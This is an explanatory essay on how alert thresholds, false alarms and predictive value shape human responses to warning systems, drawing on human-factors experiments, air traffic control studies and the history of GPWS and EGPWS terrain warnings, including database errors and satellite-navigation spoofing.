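A hypothetical collision warning gives 1,000 alerts. Fifty come from sensor errors, 800 concern situations the crews had under control, 130 are precautions and 20 are necessary to prevent a near collision. In one of those 20 cases, the near collision happens anyway. In one of the 800, the escape manoeuvre causes a near collision. Crews call 300 of the alerts useful: 16 of the necessary ones, 84 of the precautions and 200 of those about situations under control.

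| An alert counts as true if | True alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| a near collision followed it | 2 | 0.2% |
| a near collision would have happened without it | 20 | 2% |
| there was a real risk | 150 | 15% |
| the crew called it useful | 300 | 30% |
| the other aircraft was where the system placed it | 950 | 95% |

Fuzzy scoring can give several more values for the PPV, depending on the hazard assigned to each kind of alert. With a hazard of 1 for necessary alerts, 0.5 for precautions, 0.1 for situations already under control and 0 for errors, the PPV is 16.5%. Raising the hazard for situations already under control to 0.3 increases the PPV to 32.5%.

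A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% for the same equipment that a critic rates at 0.2%, and one of the two alerts the critic counts as true caused the near collision that followed it. The 2% figure is the relevant one for choosing a threshold, because the harm from a miss or a false alert is the difference between what happens with the alert and what happens without it. An engineer looking for faulty sensors would need the 95% figure, and an airline worried that its crews are losing patience would learn most from the 30% figure.

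Even the 2% does not distinguish between very different kinds of alerts. Eliminating all 50 sensor errors would raise it to 2.1%, and so would eliminating 50 of the alerts about situations that were under control. The drivers in Lees and Lee's study would probably have noticed the difference, since they trusted a system with understandable mistakes much more than one whose mistakes seemed random.

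## How people respond when most alerts are false

Psychologists have long suspected that people may respond more slowly, or stop responding, after repeated false alerts. They call this the cry-wolf effect, after Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). The calculations of the best threshold left it out, because they assumed that crews treat every alert the same way, however many false ones they have heard.

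Ignoring alerts could easily outweigh the benefit of a well-chosen threshold. If crews ignored half of the imaginary system's alerts at random, they would act on only about 50 of the 100 hazards, though the system detects 99. The much stricter threshold, at which half the alerts are true, detects 81.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system alerts, as when a pilot climbs at once on hearing a collision warning. Reliance is refraining from action or checking while the system is silent, as when a pilot stops scanning the traffic display because no warning has sounded.

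In theory, false alerts should reduce compliance because they lower the PPV. Misses should reduce reliance because they lower the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the probability that there is no hazard when the system is silent. The imaginary system's PPV is only 1%, but its NPV is 99.9999%, so a pilot with 1,000 encounters a year would meet a missed hazard about once in 1,000 years. That pilot would have plenty of reason to doubt the alerts but almost no reason to worry when the system is silent.

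Relying too much on alerts is also dangerous. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, a doctoral dissertation (Colcombe, 2006), describes research on complacency, in which people stop checking the raw data because the system has always caught the problem. The system's first miss is then the most harmful, because nobody is looking for it.

People can also comply too much. Participants in Meyer's experiment partly adjusted to how valid a warning was, but they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging.

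### Slower responses and ignored alerts

Getty and colleagues tested how PPV affects the speed of response. Participants did a tracking task while waiting for warnings, with bonuses and penalties that rewarded both accurate tracking and quick responses. Responses were fast when PPV was high and mostly slow when it was low. At intermediate values, they split into a fast group and a slow group. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, place the change from fast to slow between a PPV of 0.39, where most responses were still quick, and 0.25, where most were slow.

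Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs. By the cost rule, dropping the tracking task at once is worthwhile when PPV exceeds C_FA/(C_FA + C_M), where C_FA is now the cost of an unneeded interruption and C_M the cost of a late response to a real danger. Switching at a PPV between 0.25 and 0.39 makes sense if a late response is 1.6 to 3 times as bad as an interruption, so responding slowly to a dubious warning can be sensible. But if a late response to a collision warning is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded response, a pilot who can't check the warning should respond at once even when PPV is 1%.

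In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alerts, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alerts that were true, a strategy known as probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alerts or to none.

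Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. If 75% of alerts are true and a student responds to a random 75% of them, the student is right 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the time. A student who responded to every alert would be right 75% of the time. When hazards are rare, matching can miss nearly all of them. A crew that matched its responses to the imaginary system's PPV would act on one alert in 100, so it would respond to only about one of the 99 hazards that the system detects.

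People ignore far fewer alerts when they can check them against other data. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants and PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9. When participants could not check the alerts and PPV was 0.5 or less, most participants left a significant number unanswered. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller when they could check, even if checking took more effort. Participants ignored more alerts again when they were given an additional task.

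The experiments disagree about how common matching is. Schuler's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reviews this research and reports that most of Manzey's participants who couldn't check alerts responded to nearly all of them or nearly none. Schuler points out that a person who responds to every alert at first and later stops would count as using a mixed strategy over the whole session, so some of the apparent matching in these experiments may come from people changing their minds.

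A driving experiment found almost the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, put 40 drivers in a simulator with warnings about four kinds of collision. Each driver completed one drive with 24 true and 8 false warnings and another with 8 true and 24 false. Drivers correctly took no action at 98.3% of the false warnings when most warnings were true, but at only 60.7% when most were false. They responded to frontal collisions and lane departures about equally fast on both drives, and were slower with the less reliable warnings only when a vehicle was approaching from behind. The main problem with the unreliable warnings was unneeded braking and swerving.

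### Do false alerts and misses act separately?

If Meyer's distinction is right, false alerts should not reduce reliance, and misses should not reduce compliance. Schuler describes two experiments that tested this. In the earlier one, Dixon and Wickens (2006) had participants fly a simulated mission while watching for system failures. An aid detected 10 failures and made either five false alerts or five misses. The two kinds of error had largely separate effects. Participants monitored for failures less well when the aid gave false alerts. They did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures, presumably because they spent more time checking the gauges themselves.

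To separate the effects of false alerts and misses, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared no aid, a perfect aid, a 60% reliable aid that made only false alerts, and a 60% reliable aid that made only misses. Misses reduced reliance, as the theory predicts. False alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, even though the aid that gave them never missed anything, so participants could always trust its silence. Participants with the false-alert aid also did worse at tracking than those with no aid.

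One possible reason is that people form a general opinion of a system, and false alerts are much easier to notice than misses. But Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that people were more sensitive to misses than to false alerts. A fall in PPV from 90% to 70% reduced unchecked compliance by roughly 25%, and a smaller fall in NPV, from 98% to 93%, reduced unchecked reliance by about the same amount.

Schuler combined 22 studies published between 1996 and 2021 in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. Each ten-point rise in PPV was associated with a 7.4-point rise in the share of alerts people followed without checking, and each ten-point rise in NPV with an 8.9-point rise in the share of silences they accepted without checking. The two slopes did not differ significantly, so the pooled evidence does not show that misses do more damage than false alerts.

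In the same analysis, people checked more as aids got worse, but only three of the studies measured how often they checked alerts and only two how often they checked silences. People followed and checked alerts about equally often at a PPV of 70%, and silences at an NPV of 60%. Schuler also averaged over whole sessions and left out response times. The fitted lines are a poor guide to behavior at a PPV of 1%, far below the range most of these experiments covered.

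### A lenient threshold in the cockpit

In practice, moving the threshold changes both kinds of error together. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, and watched a traffic display on which a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. An aid warned them of any aircraft it predicted would pass within 3 miles. Its threshold was balanced in the first experiment and lenient in the second.

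| | Balanced threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per 80 aircraft | 10 | 4 |
| False alerts per 80 aircraft | 10 | 16 |
| PPV | 78% | about 70% |
| Pilots' d′ in detecting conflicts | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 274 | 245 |

Pilots with the lenient aid tracked better and detected conflicts much more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better tracking to greater reliance on the aid, since pilots who expect few misses can spend less time watching the traffic. They found a mild cry-wolf effect, in which pilots responded about a second later, but only when tracking was easy or the aid gave graded alerts. They suggest that the delay may have helped accuracy, because a conflict becomes clearer as it develops.

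The researchers could not fully explain the large gain in accuracy, since the aid's own d′ hardly changed. The two experiments also used different pilots. The researchers tested compliance directly by measuring response time when the aid correctly detected a conflict. For simple on-off alerts, the result contradicted the theory, because lowering the threshold increased compliance as well as reliance.

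Colcombe's dissertation, which reports four experiments with the same kind of display, came to the opposite conclusion about the other tasks, finding that tracking and memory performance were worse with aids that had higher false-alarm rates. Both accounts may be partly right, because a lenient threshold reduces the need to watch the traffic but interrupts the pilot more often. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to much lower thresholds. Unlike in normal flight, most of their alerts were true and about half the aircraft were on conflicting paths.

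### Controllers in service

Air traffic controllers deal with false alerts every day. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to lose their required separation. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts in US en route centres were nuisances, as were 91% of the alerts about aircraft too close to the ground. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of alerts from a system in West African upper airspace, where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false.

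Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect. They used radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities to record whether each alert was true, whether and how quickly an aircraft then changed course, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

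That last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. A controller watches the radar display continuously, so an alert is often about a conflict the controller has already seen. Manzey's participants also ignored far fewer alerts when they could check them. By contrast, a student who knows only how often alerts are true can only follow an alert or guess.

Motives differ too, since a student who ignores an alert loses part of a small bonus, while a controller may have to explain a near collision. Many false conflict alerts also have a visible cause, such as two aircraft that really are converging until one levels off. In Lees and Lee's experiment, understandable errors like these did not lower drivers' trust.

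The field study doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. Because 47% of its alerts were false, the PPV was 53%, well above the level at which Getty's participants slowed down. If the comparison used one value per facility, it also had little statistical power, because with five points a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual 5% significance level. A study of the West African system, with a PPV below 1%, would be a much harder test. It would have to classify alerts without using controllers' responses. Friedman-Berg and colleagues based their estimates partly on those responses, so they could have counted an ignored true alert as a nuisance.

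### How reliable does an aid have to be?

The most quoted minimum standard for the reliability of a diagnostic aid comes from a synthesis by Wickens and Dixon (2007). As Schuler describes it, they took 35 results from 20 studies and compared people using an imperfect aid with people doing the same task unaided. Performance fell as the aid became less reliable. At a reliability of about 0.70, the aid gave no net benefit, and below that people did better without it. Wickens and Colcombe put the cut-off at around 0.75 and add that people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better without it.

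Later experiments roughly fit this. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but the 60% aid did not.

A single reliability cut-off is still a weak basis for a specification. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in Wickens and Dixon's results, and the rest came from other factors, probably including the difficulty of the task and how well people could do it alone. An aid that is right 65% of the time may help someone who would otherwise be guessing, but it would probably hinder an expert.

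The standard also fails when hazards are rare, because reliability here means the percentage of correct decisions, and a system that never alerted would easily meet it. In most experiments, hazards are common enough that reliability and PPV are fairly close, but in real use they can be almost unrelated.

Schuler's crossing point, the PPV at which people switch from following alerts to checking them, is about 70%. He notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's figure. But their figure is the overall reliability at which an aid stops helping, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

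Reliability can also be hard to measure. The FAA did its own meta-analysis of reliability research to find an acceptable accuracy for the conflict probe in its en route system. It noted that the probe's accuracy could appear very high or very low depending on how analysts measured it.

### The best threshold for device and person together

Sorkin and Woods (1985) treated an alerting device and the person monitoring it as a single detection system with two stages. The device applies its threshold to its own evidence, and the person combines the result with other evidence to make the final decision. The threshold that is best for the device alone is generally not the best for the two together, because the person can discard some false alerts but can also ignore true ones. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods's analysis showed that the person and device together may do better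 than the person alone only when the device's false-alarm rate is relatively low.

In the imaginary system, the best threshold depends heavily on how the crew responds to alerts. Suppose again that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded manoeuvre. One crew obeys every alert. Another checks each alert, confirming 99% of the real hazards and wrongly accepting 5% of the false ones, and each check is one-twentieth as bad as an unneeded manoeuvre. A third can't check alerts, so it responds to a share of them equal to the PPV.

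| Crew's response to alerts | Best threshold | Hazards detected, of 100 | False alerts per million encounters | Hazards acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys all | 2.82 | 97 | 2,400 | 97 |
| Checks each one | 2.33 | 99 | 10,000 | 98 |
| Matches response rate to PPV | 4.25 | 66 | 11 | 56 |

The crew that checks alerts does best with a lenient threshold, because it can easily dismiss most false alerts. With the threshold that is best for the obedient crew, its errors would be equivalent to about 4,600 unneeded manoeuvres per million encounters, compared with 3,000 at the lenient threshold. The matching crew needs a threshold so strict that the system misses a third of the hazards. With the obedient crew's threshold, PPV would be 4%, and the matching crew would act on about four hazards in 100. Helping this crew check its alerts would save far more lives than finding its best threshold. The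 matching crew is an extreme case, but it shows why a designer should know how people will respond before lowering a threshold.

Workload could reverse the advice to set a lenient threshold. If a thousand pilots shared the million encounters, each would get ten false alerts a year and could easily check them. A single controller who got all 10,000 would check them hastily or not at all, and would need a stricter threshold. This may be why Sorkin and Woods favoured a low false-alarm rate for systems with a human monitor.

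The person also has a threshold, which should change with every alert. Suppose a pilot can tell hazards from harmless traffic by eye with a d′ of 2. With no warning system, the pilot's best threshold is 2.15 standard deviations above the average for harmless traffic. An alert from the imaginary system multiplies the odds of a hazard by 99, so the threshold should drop by ln(99)/2, or 2.30, to about −0.15. The pilot would then act on 98% of the hazards that the system detects. After silence, the threshold should instead rise by 2.30, to about 4.45.

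People seem to make only part of this change. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people move their threshold in the right direction after an aid's judgment, but less than they should. If the pilot moved the threshold only halfway, to 1.0, they would act on 84% of the 99 detected hazards and fail to act on about 16, instead of two.

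This reluctance can waste most of the value of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and gave an estimate of certainty with each judgment. The combined performance of the people and the aid was close to that of the least efficient model compared. People also used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's judgments.

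### Graded alerts

A likelihood alert has more than two states, so it can indicate how probable the hazard is. In principle, a designer can then keep misses low without making every alert equally doubtful. Suppose the imaginary system gives a "warning" above 3.77 standard deviations and a "caution" between 2.33 and 3.77. About half the warnings would be true, with 81 true alerts and about 81 false ones. The cautions would include the other 18 detected hazards and about 9,900 false alerts, so only about one in 550 would be true. Crews would have good reason to believe a warning but even less reason to believe a caution than the original alert, and the cautions would help only if crews checked them.

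Experiments provide limited support for graded alerts. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) compared on-off alerts with graded alerts that had four states. Six students completed roughly 8,000 trials of tracking a target and monitoring numbers. The graded alerts improved monitoring only when the tracking was difficult, and they had no effect on the tracking. St. John and Manes (2002) found that graded visual alerts improved accuracy in a search task, but their participants had no other task.

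Wickens and Colcombe also tested graded alerts with three levels, the middle one for aircraft predicted to pass at 3 or 4 miles, and found no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with graded alerts than with on-off alerts. In the second, graded alerts reduced accuracy when tracking was difficult. Colcombe also found in dissertation research that graded alerts did not offset the harm from a lower threshold.

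This was not a very favourable test of graded alerts. The counts in the second experiment give a PPV of 71% for the highest level and 72% for the simple on-off alert, so the highest level was no more believable. The middle level was true 50% of the time, and 52% of all the aircraft were on conflicting paths, so a middle alert gave pilots almost no information, but they still had to notice it and decide what to do. Graded alerts can help only if the levels differ substantially in PPV, which requires some of the system's evidence to be much stronger than the rest.

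Designers can also tell people how often the alerts are true. Schuler cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2009) on imperfect target-identification aids for soldiers, in which participants who knew the aid's PPV relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. In Schuler's own experiments, people with such information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster. The wording also matters. In Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), 48 physicians correctly worked out the predictive value of medical tests in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. Pilots would probably find "about one alert in 100 is real" easier to use than a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a base rate.

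Without this information, people have to learn a system's reliability from experience, which can take a long time. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) in which people classified vessels with an aid that was either 60% or 90% reliable. They used it too little at first and adjusted slowly. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people increased their use slowly when a poor aid improved and reduced it more sharply when a good one got worse. When an airline replaces a badly tuned warning system, its crews may therefore take some time to respond to the better one as they should.

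## Terrain warnings: from GPWS to enhanced GPWS

In the 1990s, airlines began replacing the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) with an enhanced version (EGPWS). The old system gave many nuisance alerts and sometimes warned too late. A new threshold could not have fixed both problems without better evidence.

Both systems guard against controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground or water without realizing the danger. In December 1974 a Boeing 727 descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and struck a mountain. US regulators then required GPWS on large turbine-powered aircraft.

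### What the original system measured

GPWS relies on a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground below to measure the aircraft's height above it. A computer combines this height with a few other readings and applies a set of rules called modes. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, gives their names, which describe what each one detects:

| Mode | Alerts on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Excessive descent rate |
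| 2 | Excessive closure rate with the terrain |
| 3 | Loss of altitude after takeoff |
| 4 | Too little clearance with the landing gear or flaps not set for landing |
| 5 | Descent below the glideslope, the radio beam that leads down to the runway |

Setting the gear and flaps for landing inhibits Mode 4, because an aircraft in that configuration should be near the ground.

None of these readings measures the ground ahead. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 240 knots, or 405 feet per second, over ground that rises one foot in every eight. Its radio altitude falls by about 51 feet per second. At a height of 1,500 feet, it will hit the slope in about 30 seconds if the slope continues. If the slope instead ends in a ridge 500 feet above the ground now beneath the aircraft, the aircraft will clear the ridge by 1,000 feet. For the next ten seconds, every reading is the same in both cases, so an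 alert that sounds in that time for the continuing slope must also sound for the ridge.

Steeper ground leaves less time. If it rises one foot for every two feet of horizontal distance, the aircraft goes from 1,500 feet to impact in about seven seconds. An aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-225-10*, cautions that its ground collision avoidance system will give little or no warning before a sheer wall unless gradually rising terrain comes first, and usually none if the crew descends steadily into terrain in the landing configuration.

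### Complaints and rescues

The earliest accounts of GPWS give counts of nuisance alerts but no rate per flight. Porter and Loomis (1981), in *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, examined 258 reports that pilots and controllers had sent to a US safety reporting system since 1976. In 29 of them, the pilot or controller complained of a false or inappropriate alert from GPWS or from a similar radar-based system for controllers. More than half of these complaints concerned distraction and loss of confidence, and four concerned the risk that a sudden climb would cause a mid-air collision. One pilot thought GPWS "much more likely to cause an accident than it is to prevent one".

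The same files contained 18 incidents in which one of the two systems gave the first warning. Porter and Loomis judged that six of these would otherwise have ended in disaster. In a separate study, they counted 17 accidents of this type among US air carriers in 1971–1975, and only two in 1976–1980, after the warnings came into use. In one of those two, GPWS sounded and the crew ignored it.

They put the probability that chance explained the fall at less than seven in a million. That figure matches a calculation that treats 17 as the exact number to expect in five years. Allowing for chance in the earlier count too raises the probability to about 1 in 2,700, which is still strong evidence that something changed. The evidence that GPWS was responsible is weaker, because the controllers' system arrived in the same period and regulators had acted after an unusually bad run of accidents.

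*The Operation of Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)* (1995), by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, covers 113 warnings reported between April and December 1994. Crews classed 66 as nuisances, 21 as technical faults and 26 as genuine, so by their judgment the PPV was 23%. The true figure may be higher, because the investigators thought some of the "nuisance" warnings were valid. Mode 2, the closure-rate mode, produced 74 of the 113. Forty reports concerned Canberra, and most of those involved a runway whose approach passes over or near several peaks.

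### Why a new threshold was not enough

In *Markov Model of Terrain for Evaluation of Ground Proximity Warning System Thresholds*, Kuchar (2001) estimated the probability of an accident after a GPWS alert. He built a statistical model of terrain from a real terrain database and used it to run a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the current state. The simulation covered the warning, the pilot's reaction delay and the pull-up manoeuvre over different types of terrain.

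His example was mode 1, the descent-rate alert. The probability of a collision after the alert was below 1 in 100 million over relatively flat terrain, even at high descent rates, but more than 1 in 100 over steep, rapidly changing terrain. On an SOC curve, the same threshold would therefore have a probability of a successful alert above 0.99999999 over the flat terrain and below 0.99 over the steep terrain.

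Earlier alerts would help in the mountains, but Kuchar found that changing the thresholds alone would not solve the problem because it would increase nuisance alarms. He also calculated the gains from faster responses and harder pull-ups, which would make alerts more useful without making them earlier.

Parasuraman and colleagues reproduce an ROC curve from Kuchar's work on GPWS over steep terrain, with the Boeing 767's threshold marked. They describe the false-alarm rate at that threshold as fairly high, though it is at most 0.1, where the graph's horizontal axis ends. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but increase missed hazards.

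### Adding a map

EGPWS adds a stored database of terrain, obstacles and runways, and compares it with the aircraft's position. In the example of the rising ground, the database shows whether the slope ends in a ridge or continues into a mountain. The two cases, which gave the same radio altimeter readings, now produce different evidence, which raises d′.

The system still needs a threshold, and one part of it is how far ahead to search. Conner and Johnson (2009), in *Ground Proximity Warning System*, a Honeywell patent, describe a basic look-ahead distance of two turning radii plus some reaction time:

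D = 2V²/(g tan φ) + Vt,

where V is the ground speed, φ the bank angle in the turn, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the reaction time. The patent's figures fit a bank angle of 30° and a reaction time of ten seconds. At 250 knots, D is then about 3.9 nautical miles, or 55 seconds of flight.

Because D grows with the square of speed, it soon covers a lot of terrain that the crew will never approach. An earlier version therefore capped it at 4 nautical miles to limit nuisance alerts, but at 360 knots an aircraft covers that distance in only 40 seconds. In the patent, D at high speeds is instead the distance flown in 60 seconds. At 400 knots, that is 6.7 nautical miles, compared with 9.2 from the formula. The system also shortens the distance as the aircraft nears a runway.

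EGPWS also has a terrain clearance floor to catch normal-looking descents that end short of the runway, a problem the look-ahead function alone does not solve. The floor is a minimum height set for the area around each runway in the database. If the aircraft drops below it, the system announces "too low, terrain", whatever the position of the gear and flaps. *Indispensable Upgrades* (Bateman, 2008) describes a Federal Express Boeing 727 that hit trees short of the runway at Tallahassee in 2002. Its GPWS met the requirements of the time but gave no warning. According to Bateman, up-to-date EGPWS with satellite positioning would have warned the crew 20 seconds before impact.

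Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on an ROC plot. Suppose a system that measures only the ground below has a d′ of 3, and adding a map raises d′ to 4.65, the value for the imaginary system. Both systems monitor a million cases, 100 of which are hazards, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alerts.

| | No map (d′ = 3) | Map (d′ = 4.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught, of 100, when F is 0.01 | 75 | 99 |
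| F needed to catch 99 hazards | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Hazards caught at the best threshold | 77 | 97 |
| False alerts at the best threshold | 11,700 | 2,400 |

On the plot, the curve for the system with a map passes much closer to the upper left corner, where H is 1 and F is 0. Without the map, a designer could raise the number of hazards caught from 77 to 99 only by accepting about 250,000 false alerts. At the best threshold, the system with the map catches 20 more hazards and gives about 80% fewer false alerts.

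### Alerts in service

Most of the data on EGPWS comes from its manufacturer, Honeywell. Bateman was Honeywell's chief engineer for flight safety technologies and developed both generations of the system. Honeywell's units record the 20 seconds before each alert and the 10 seconds after it, and airlines can choose to send in the recordings. Honeywell has the most detailed evidence, but it also has a commercial interest in showing that the remaining faults lie with airlines that haven't updated their equipment.

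A UK Civil Aviation Authority study provides an independent check. It covered UK operators from April 2005 to March 2006 and, according to Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*, estimated about 26 "hard" warnings, the most urgent kind, per million flights. False and nuisance warnings were about seven times as frequent as genuine ones, which implies a PPV of about 12%. In the recorded flight data, however, 12 of the 54 hard warnings were genuine (22%). The authority also used pilots' reports, which may explain the difference, and it suspected that pilots were under-reporting and misreporting warnings.

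In reply, Bateman told FlightGlobal that Honeywell's data from 500,000 flights in 2005 suggested as many as 60 warnings per million departures. That rate amounts to only about 30 warnings in the sample, so the two estimates are closer than they look. He attributed about two-thirds of unwanted warnings to database errors.

In 2008, Bateman claimed that aircraft with the recommended equipment had less than one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights. That allows up to 50 per million flights, nearly twice the UK estimate for all hard warnings, but the two figures are not comparable if he was also counting milder cautions, as he may have been. The claim also excluded more than half of the 18,000 large jets with EGPWS, because they did not feed it a position directly from satellite navigation.

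The largest data set comes from Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell, whose analysis of more than 18 million flights Darby summarizes. It shows that the causes of unwanted alerts differ widely by mode:

- 57% of mode 4 alerts were false, mainly because of incorrect radio altitudes or faulty gear and flap switches.
- 98% of mode 2 alerts occurred on aircraft with older software, without satellite positioning or without geometric altitude, a calculated altitude that corrects for errors in the pressure altimeter.
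- Almost half of the alerts from the look-ahead function and the clearance floor occurred because the destination runway was missing from the database.

The 98% is a share of alerts, so we can't tell how much the upgrades help without knowing what share of flights the less-equipped aircraft made. Their rate of mode 2 alerts per flight was 49 times that of the other aircraft if they made half the flights, but only about five times if they made 90%.

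Either ratio would be a large improvement, and adding a map alone could not have produced it. If EGPWS only ran its look-ahead function alongside the old modes, it could add alerts but not remove any. The newer software presumably also uses the better position data to limit mode 2 alerts.

Pilots responded to most alerts at similar rates, although Ishihara had expected them to respond more readily to "pull up" than to milder alerts. The most common response time was two seconds for every mode he timed. The recordings contain no date, time or weather, so many of the alerts may have sounded in clear daylight, when procedures did not require pilots to respond.

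The field data measure alerts and responses, not accidents avoided. Darby writes that EGPWS has significantly reduced the risk of controlled flight into terrain, but gives no accident counts like those of Porter and Loomis.

### When the map is out of date

If a runway is missing from the database, the system treats a normal landing there as a descent into open ground. Old software or an old database can also cause missed alerts. FlightGlobal reports that a Mexicana Airbus A319 descending into Zacatecas, Mexico, clipped power lines 0.6 nautical miles from the runway without any alert. Its software's protected floor stopped 1 nautical mile short of the runway end. A free upgrade would have extended the floor to within 0.25 nautical miles.

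In its 2022 assessment *Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS) Database Validity*, IATA, the airlines' trade association, says that an outdated database may cause false warnings and prevent legitimate ones. If both kinds of error increase, the system has lost discriminability. IATA adds that crews can come to see ignoring alerts as normal, and that some operators tell crews to dismiss them in certain circumstances.

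Some newer aircraft can receive database updates wirelessly, but on older ones a mechanic must update a memory card in the cockpit. One large European airline told IATA that updating all its aircraft of a single type usually took a month.

### When the position is wrong

Interference with satellite navigation can make EGPWS warnings unreliable even if the terrain database is perfect. Jamming blocks the signals, while spoofing replaces them with fake ones that make the receiver calculate a false position. EGPWS may then issue a pull-up warning when the aircraft is clear of terrain, because the false position is over high ground, or fail to warn of a mountain ahead, because the false position is over the sea.

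*Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), lists spurious "pull up" alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led crews to climb rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain warnings also take priority over traffic collision alerts, so a crew obeying a false one could climb towards another aircraft. False terrain warnings can therefore be dangerous, contrary to the usual assumption that false alerts do little harm.

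Official figures show how common the interference is, but not how many terrain warnings it causes. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the rate at which aircraft in its data programme lost satellite signals:

| Year | Signal losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

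Spoofing counts are less certain. BB.lv's *Aircraft Leap of a Thousand Miles* (2026) attributes a figure of nearly 1,000 cases a day worldwide in 2025 to the FAA. EASA counted about 6,000 cases in a year. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* gives that year as 2024, but RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of that article, gives it as 2025. The summary also says that a quarter of the cases occurred during approach and that the true number may be 50 times the reported number. IATA mentions a proposal to analyse EGPWS activations linked to interference, which would provide the missing count.

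Because terrain warnings are normally rare, even a few spurious ones could matter a lot. If one signal loss in 1,000 produced a false "pull up", the 2025 rate of signal loss would add 57 false warnings per million flights to the 26 warnings that the UK authority estimated. Assuming about three of those 26 were genuine, PPV would fall from about 12% to 4%. The effect would be concentrated near conflict zones, where PPV would be much lower still.

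Crews cannot simply distrust the system in those areas and trust it elsewhere. A 2024 working group on spoofing, whose findings ICAO circulated, reported that the ground proximity warning may not work correctly after spoofing even when the true signal returns. The group called this its greatest safety concern and described the number of false alerts as "astounding". The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) quotes a similar fear that pilots used to discounting fake warnings may dismiss a real one.

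The original GPWS is less vulnerable because its basic modes do not need a position. In one incident that Porter and Loomis describe, a crew had been told to fly at 11,000 feet, but low air pressure meant that the aircraft was 1,400 feet lower than its pressure altimeter showed. GPWS sounded because its radio altimeter measured the height above the ground correctly, without a map, a satellite or a pressure setting. The aircraft came within 800 feet of the ground before it began to climb.

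A radio altimeter can also help a crew check an EGPWS alert. Radio altimeters typically read only up to about 2,500 feet, so a "pull up" in cruise with no reading is probably false. The check is less useful nearer the ground, because a radio altimeter can show plenty of clearance just before a cliff. Checking first also conflicts with the standard advice. According to the Australian investigators, the Flight Safety Foundation tells pilots to pull up without stopping to evaluate the warning, unless they are in clear daylight and can immediately confirm that it is false. Checking first saves some crews from a dangerous climb, but in cloud near real mountains it uses seconds the crew may need to escape.

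## Inhibiting alerts by flight phase, altitude and configuration

The right alert threshold depends on where the aircraft is and what it is doing. For example, a "pull up" command can save a crew near mountains but endanger one in busy airspace. Designers often account for this with an inhibit, a rule that suppresses an alert in a stated context, such as below a given height.

Under the cost rule, the best threshold is where the likelihood ratio equals ((1 − p)/p) × (C_FA/C_M), and p, C_FA and C_M all change during a flight. The base rate, p, falls where aircraft routinely pass close to one another safely. The cost of a false alert, C_FA, rises when the crew is busy landing. The net cost of a miss, C_M, falls when the crew has no safe way to respond, because an alert then helps little.

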